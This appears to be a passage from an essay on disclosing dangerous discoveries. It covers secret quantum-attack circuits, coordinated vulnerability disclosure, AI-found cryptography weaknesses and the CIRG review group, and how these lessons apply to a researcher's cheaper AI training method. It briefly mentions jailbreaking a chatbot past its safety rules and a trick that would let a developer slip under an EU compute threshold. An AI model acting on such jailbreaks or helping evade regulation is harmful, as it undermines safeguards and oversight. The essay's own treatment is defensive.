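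The secret lasted two months. Gidney (2026), in *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, reports that André Schrottenloher, a researcher in Rennes, matched the hidden circuits and slightly improved on one measure of the resources they use. He had read the Google team's earlier papers. One of these, published four months before the proof, was about a different quantum algorithm but described a more efficient way to multiply, and multiplication uses more resources than any other part of the attack. To keep the circuits secret, the team would have had to keep that technique secret too.

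Gidney hadn't expected the secret to last the year anyway. He argues that announcing a hidden solution draws people to the problem, and quantum computing is such a small field that the number working on the problem could easily grow a hundredfold. One group was already setting up a public challenge because of the paper. People also solve problems faster once they know a solution exists. And if quantum computers could already run the attack, criminals could have learned from the proof whom to threaten. He concluded, "We should just publish openly." Bischoff's Scientific American article, *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results*, also says the secrecy backfired.

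I would put it less strongly. The team wanted to warn people without helping attackers, and the warning got out. No quantum computer could run the circuit in 2026, so its rediscovery did no immediate harm. But two months of secrecy is very little time when replacing the encryption takes years.

Dana could use the same method to prove that she has a small model with a certain test score. It would be simpler to let a trusted evaluator send questions to the model without seeing how she trained it. Either way, if she announced a tenfold saving, others would know there was something to look for, and if she had described her earlier experiments online, they would know where to start. Releasing the result in increasing detail is therefore riskier than it looks, because the first step may give away much of the secret.

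### Telling whoever can fix it

Security researchers have argued for decades about what to do on finding a flaw in somebody else's software. If they publish at once, attackers can use the flaw before anyone repairs it. If they say nothing, the owner may never repair it. Most now favour a compromise, coordinated vulnerability disclosure:

1. The finder reports the flaw privately to whoever can fix it.
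2. They agree on a deadline, or the finder sets one. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for such flaws, normally allows 90 days.
3. The owner repairs the software and sends out an update.
4. The finder publishes the details, ideally after users have had time to install the update. Trail of Bits gives 30 days as current good practice.

Users remain exposed in the meantime without knowing it, and the method fails if an attacker finds the flaw first. The deadline is there because an owner has little reason to hurry if the flaw won't be made public.

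It also works for some discoveries in mathematics. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview, working mostly alone for about 60 hours, had found a weakness in HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. For the smallest test version, the weakness cut the work needed to recover a secret key from about 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million. According to *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (Birch, 2026), HAWK's designers confirmed the finding and withdrew the scheme from the US standards process. HAWK had designers who could act on the finding, and withdrawal was enough because the scheme was still under evaluation.

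Anthropic's next results, which had no single owner, concerned lattices, the mathematics behind two of the main post-quantum standards. According to Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, the company sent drafts to independent cryptographers and the US government on 16 November and published the papers on 30 November. The same day, some of those cryptographers published an assessment as part of the new Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG). CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains that the new attack would in theory be faster than known ones on much larger versions of the problem, but is far slower against the standards in use. So readers got the result and an expert opinion of it together, which is a good model for releasing anything alarming.

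The two weeks before that went less smoothly. An Anthropic engineer shared a link to CIRG's website, which created an attention hazard by listing a forthcoming statement without describing it. *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab* (Tangermann, 2026) describes the speculation that followed. By Monday morning, Germany's cybersecurity agency was examining claims that somebody had broken RSA-2048, a very widely used form of encryption.

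CIRG is a standing reviewer of the kind that AI researchers have proposed for their own field. Its 21 members serve in a personal capacity and advise on disclosure. When it launched, its website didn't specify how it would choose cases or whether it had any formal authority, as Otto (2026) noted in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*. CIRG has asked AI companies to share what they tried, including which systems resisted attack and how much effort they spent. If companies did the same for failed training methods, people like Krueger could look up whether somebody had already tried their idea.

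On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery. Both companies plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by mid-2027. According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), a week of conflicting warnings had unsettled markets by then. The partial disclosure gave defenders a reason to act but left everyone else guessing how serious the weaknesses were.

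### When there is nothing to fix

In all these cases, the people who receive the warning can patch the software, withdraw the scheme, or move to different mathematics, even if that takes years. No similar repair exists for a cheaper way to train AI, because nobody can make a method like Dana's stop working.

A training method has no owner either. The large AI companies are best able to judge it, but they are also best able to use it. A software company told of a flaw 90 days before publication uses the time to remove the danger, whereas an AI company told of a training method 90 days early would gain a 90-day lead over its competitors.

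Some AI discoveries fit the procedure. If Dana had found a way to make an existing chatbot ignore its safety rules, the company that runs the chatbot could fix it, and she should report it there first. Her training trick might also weaken a regulation. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. If her trick cut the calculations needed tenfold, a developer could build an equally capable model with 10²⁴ and stay well below the threshold. Regulators could respond if they knew the size of the reduction, without knowing the method. But they already know that training an equally capable model takes fewer calculations every year, so one more private warning might not change much.

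If Dana and her adviser decide to keep the method private, they can still borrow the idea of a deadline and pick a date, perhaps six months away, to search the literature again and reconsider. In the meantime, she can post a hash and show the document to the few safety researchers who would use it. If somebody else has published the method by that date, she can release her own account and any safety findings that go with it. If nobody has, they can check whether the safety benefit has become clearer and set another date.
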